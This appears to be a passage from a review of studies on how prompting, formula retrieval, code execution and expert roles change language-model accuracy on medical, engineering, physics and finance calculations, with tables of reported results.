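Providing the formula raised GLM-4.6V's accuracy by 29.6 points. Adding the guidance raised it by another half a point, or six more correct cases, but GLM-4.7 got four fewer cases correct with the guidance.

Several scores exist in older and newer versions, and the added text specified which version the benchmark used, so the result does not show that the models could not reproduce the formula in 30% of cases. Both models could also run Python, so the ordinary prompt did not test written arithmetic alone. Krohn-Grimberghe also found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's own calculators, including a misspelt variable name that removed the points for liver disease from one score.

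Step-by-step prompts helped GPT-4o considerably on a cleaned-up set of 940 of these cases. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, none larger than GPT-4o. On the questions that use an equation, GPT-4o got 14.0% right with a direct answer and 43.9% with a chain of thought, which was marked much more strictly. A direct answer needed only the right final number, but a chain of thought also needed the right formula, values and arithmetic.

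For the same reason, the apparent losses in some other models are hard to interpret. Qwen3-14B fell from 46.6% to 43.4%, but the stricter marking could explain that. The stricter marking also lowered GPT-4o's chain-of-thought accuracy on all the cases, from 62.7% when only the final answer counted to 43.6% when every step did. Part of that difference comes from rounding, because the original benchmark accepts answers within 5% and the new marking is far less tolerant.

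The researchers then used a language model as a judge to count the errors that Llama 3.1 8B made with different forms of help. One answer can contain several types of error.

| Help given | Wrong formula | Wrong value from the notes | Wrong unit conversion | Arithmetic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 757 | 301 | 204 | 426 |
| A worked example of the same calculator | 295 | 194 | 82 | 455 |
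| Retrieved formula | 211 | 213 | 107 | 318 |
| Python code | 776 | 416 | 181 | 91 |
| Retrieved formula and Python code | 170 | 237 | 83 | 74 |
| Review of its own answer | 818 | 370 | 46 | 101 |

Retrieval removed most of the formula errors, and Python removed most of the arithmetic errors but none of the formula errors. Errors from using the wrong values in the notes were harder to remove, since neither a formula nor a calculator helps the model determine which of two blood tests is relevant.

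In the last row, the model's accuracy on equations fell from 8.3% to 6.8% after it reviewed its own answers, even though the review seems to have removed most of its arithmetic errors. The number of answers with missing inputs rose from 308 to 716, and a solution that goes wrong early leaves less arithmetic in which to make mistakes. A count for one type of error can therefore be misleading without the overall accuracy.

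In a further test, apparently on GPT-4o mini, accuracy was 64.7% with both retrieval and code, 53.1% without code, and 25.6% without retrieval. So in medicine too, retrieving the formula improved accuracy more than using code for the calculation.

A model can also use a tool that supplies the formula and does the arithmetic. In *AgentMD*, GPT-4 selected a clinical risk calculator from a library and ran it. It answered 87.7% of 350 questions correctly, compared with 40.9% when it used a chain of thought. GPT-3.5 improved less, from 32.1% to 54.6%, perhaps because a weaker model is worse at choosing and using the calculators. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) reports that training with reinforcement learning on medical calculations reduced errors in both extraction and arithmetic.

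### Statics, physics and engineering design

Running code can fix a model's arithmetic, but it does not correct a calculation that starts from the wrong equations. In *Assessment of ChatGPT for Engineering Statics Analysis*, Hope, Bracey and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to calculate 100 simple products of mass and acceleration. The model wrote out its steps, splitting 9.81 into 9 and 0.81 before multiplying, and its answers were off by 13.7% on average. When the researchers told it to use Python, every answer was right.

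They kept the Python instruction for a harder question about a 6-metre beam. One support stands 2 metres from the left end and the other at the right end. A load of 20 kilonewtons per metre rests on the 2 metres that overhang the left support, so the total load is 40 kilonewtons. The overhang tips the beam like a seesaw, and the right support has to hold its end down. Taking moments about the right support gives the force at the left one:

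40 × 5 ÷ 4 = 50 kilonewtons upwards

The right support therefore pulls down with 10 kilonewtons. GPT-4o gave upward forces of 10 and 30, and the reasoning model o1-preview gave 30 and 10. Both pairs add up to 40, so they pass the most obvious check, but they fail the check on moments, which neither model seems to have applied. The researchers then prompted the model to consider how the load would rotate the beam. Such a prompt may well help, but a user who needs help may not know that rotation is the key to the problem.

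Tschisgale, Maus and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems*, compared four prompts on six mechanics problems from the German Physics Olympiad. GPT-4o solved each problem 20 times with each prompt, and human raters marked the full solutions using the official scheme. The prompts were:

- the problem alone
- a request for a detailed explanation with all assumptions stated
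- the same request with a sequence to follow: assumptions, relevant concepts, solution and plausibility check
- all of this with a worked example

Asking for an explanation raised total scores moderately, by 0.65 standard deviations, and prescribing the sequence added nothing further. No single problem showed a significant difference between scores with the prescribed sequence and scores with the problem statement alone, though 20 solutions per prompt would reveal only fairly large differences. Changing the model had a much larger effect. With the same request for an explanation, o1-preview scored 1.88 standard deviations above GPT-4o.

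The worked example did help on one problem, about rocket launches. It happened to use the two physical principles that the problem required, so it seems to have helped more by supplying those principles than by demonstrating a better procedure.

Chain-of-thought prompts have mixed effects on design tasks, which have no single correct answer. In *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025), asking for a chain of thought raised the average score for digital hardware design from 35.5 to 50.5 and for control systems from 57.5 to 66.0. It made little difference to structural design (30.0 to 32.9) and lowered the score for operating systems from 36.9 to 33.3. In one signal-processing task, the model's chain-of-thought solution was more elaborate but worked less well than the two-step solution it produced without the prompt. Some of these fields have very few tasks. The share of fully successful hardware designs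 rose from 7.7% to 15.4%, which would be an increase from one design to two if there were 13 tasks.

### Finance

The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams test calculation, accounting rules and professional ethics. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 980 practice questions, once asking for only the answer and once using a step-by-step prompt.

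| Model | Level I, answer alone | Level I, step-by-step | Level II, answer alone | Level II, step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.3% | 80.9% | 55.7% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 96.1% | 96.7% | 94.3% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.6% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 92.0% |

GPT-4 gained more at Level II, where 41% of the questions need a calculation, than at Level I, where 22% do. This fits the idea that written steps help mainly with calculations, although Level II questions also come with long case descriptions. The two reasoning models hardly changed. Gemini's loss of 1.2 points at Level II amounts to two of the 176 questions.

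The prompt seemed to help some reasoning models on the written answers in Level III. Grok 4's score rose from 71.2% to 80.2% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86.6% to 92.0%, while GPT-5's stayed at 71.8%. A language model graded these answers, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that its bias toward longer text may explain part of the gain.

Nitarach, Sirichotedumrong and colleagues (2025), in *FinCoT*, come closest to testing the combination that many users write. Their prompt opened with a role such as "You are a CFA candidate", asked for steps, and added diagrams of the workflow an expert would follow in each area of finance. They tested it on 1,032 multiple-choice questions with nine open-weight models, all of 12 billion parameters or fewer. These are five of them:

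| Model | Question alone | Ordinary step-by-step prompt | Full prompt with expert workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 63.2% | 72.6% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.7% | 75.7% | 74.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.8% | 77.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 88.2% | 89.1% | 87.2% |
| DianJin-R1-7B (trained on finance) | 78.4% | 67.7% | 79.8% |

The paper's headline result is a 17.3-point gain for Qwen3-8B-Base. The ordinary step-by-step prompt achieved more than half of that gain, and the full prompt beat the ordinary one in only three of the nine models. Qwen3-8B-Base is also a base model, unlike the assistants most people use.

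Even in that model, the expert content may not have caused the improvement. The researchers also ran all 1,032 questions with the workflow for one area at a time. Accuracy was between 78.9% and 80.7% whichever workflow they used, and the economics diagram alone gave 79.3%, although most of the questions were about other areas. If the financial knowledge in the diagrams had mattered much, using the wrong diagram should have lowered accuracy more.

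### Whether the two prompts add up

No published study of professional calculations appears to have compared all four versions of the prompt (plain, expert role, step-by-step and both), so none shows whether the effects add. The quantity to measure is the interaction:

accuracy with both − accuracy with the role − accuracy with the steps + accuracy with neither

The interaction between the two prompts is zero if their effects add exactly. Suppose a model scores 50% with the plain question, 54% with the role and 62% with the step-by-step prompt. Additive effects would give 66% with both. A score of 63% would mean an interaction of −3 points, because the role would add only 1 point to the step-by-step score, compared with 4 points to the plain one.

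A negative interaction is more likely, meaning that the two prompts together would add less accuracy than the sum of their separate gains. In Kong and colleagues' early tests, roles helped most on tasks where the model had not been writing steps, and a step-by-step prompt would already provide that part of the benefit. *ReasonLab* also supports this, since telling a model to think as a reliability engineer gained no more than the ordinary step-by-step prompt. Measuring the interaction takes roughly twice as many questions as measuring a single gain of the same size, because it combines the noise of four scores instead of two.

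Khan and colleagues kept the step-by-step prompt and varied the role attached to it. On the algebra benchmark AQuA, one model scored 80.3% with a physicist role placed before the question, 79.1% with a physician role and 64.6% with a mathematician role. When the physician role came after the question, the score fell to 40.6%. Physicians would not be expected to outperform mathematicians at algebra, so the wording and position of the role, or the way the program read the answers, must have outweighed any effect of expertise.

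### Matching the remedy to the type of error

The table below gives a measured effect for each type of error in these studies. It omits the expert role because no study measured a reduction in any type of error from using one. Effect sizes cannot be compared between rows because the studies used different models and measures. The two effects for the seven-step protocol are based on scores from a judge, and the protocol followed that judge's criteria.

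| Type of error | Remedy | Measured effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering without working, in a model that does not reason by default | Step-by-step prompt | GPT-4o: 14.0% to 43.9% correct on medical equations | Wang, Xia and colleagues |
| Formula missing, misremembered or in the wrong version | Formula in the prompt | GLM-4.6V: 51.9% to 81.5% correct | Krohn-Grimberghe |
| Invented physics, or equations from another field | Retrieved equations with their conditions of use | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61% lower error rate | Zheng, Qiao and Huang |
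| Poor choice among specialised formulas | Fine-tuning on formula choice | Claude Sonnet 4.5: formula mark up 0.26 out of 2 | Zheng, Qiao and Huang |
| Wrong value taken from the text | Worked example of the same calculation | Llama 3.1 8B: 301 errors to 194 | Wang, Xia and colleagues |
| Wrong unit conversion | Worked example of the same calculation | Llama 3.1 8B: 204 errors to 82 | Wang, Xia and colleagues |
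| Arithmetic error | Python code | Llama 3.1 8B: 426 errors to 91 | Wang, Xia and colleagues |
| Unstated assumptions | Seven-step protocol | Claude Sonnet 4.5: mark up from 0.92 to 1.61 out of 2 | Zheng, Qiao and Huang |
| Implausible values left unchecked | Seven-step protocol | Claude Sonnet 4.5: mark up from 1.41 to 1.74 out of 2 | Zheng, Qiao and Huang |
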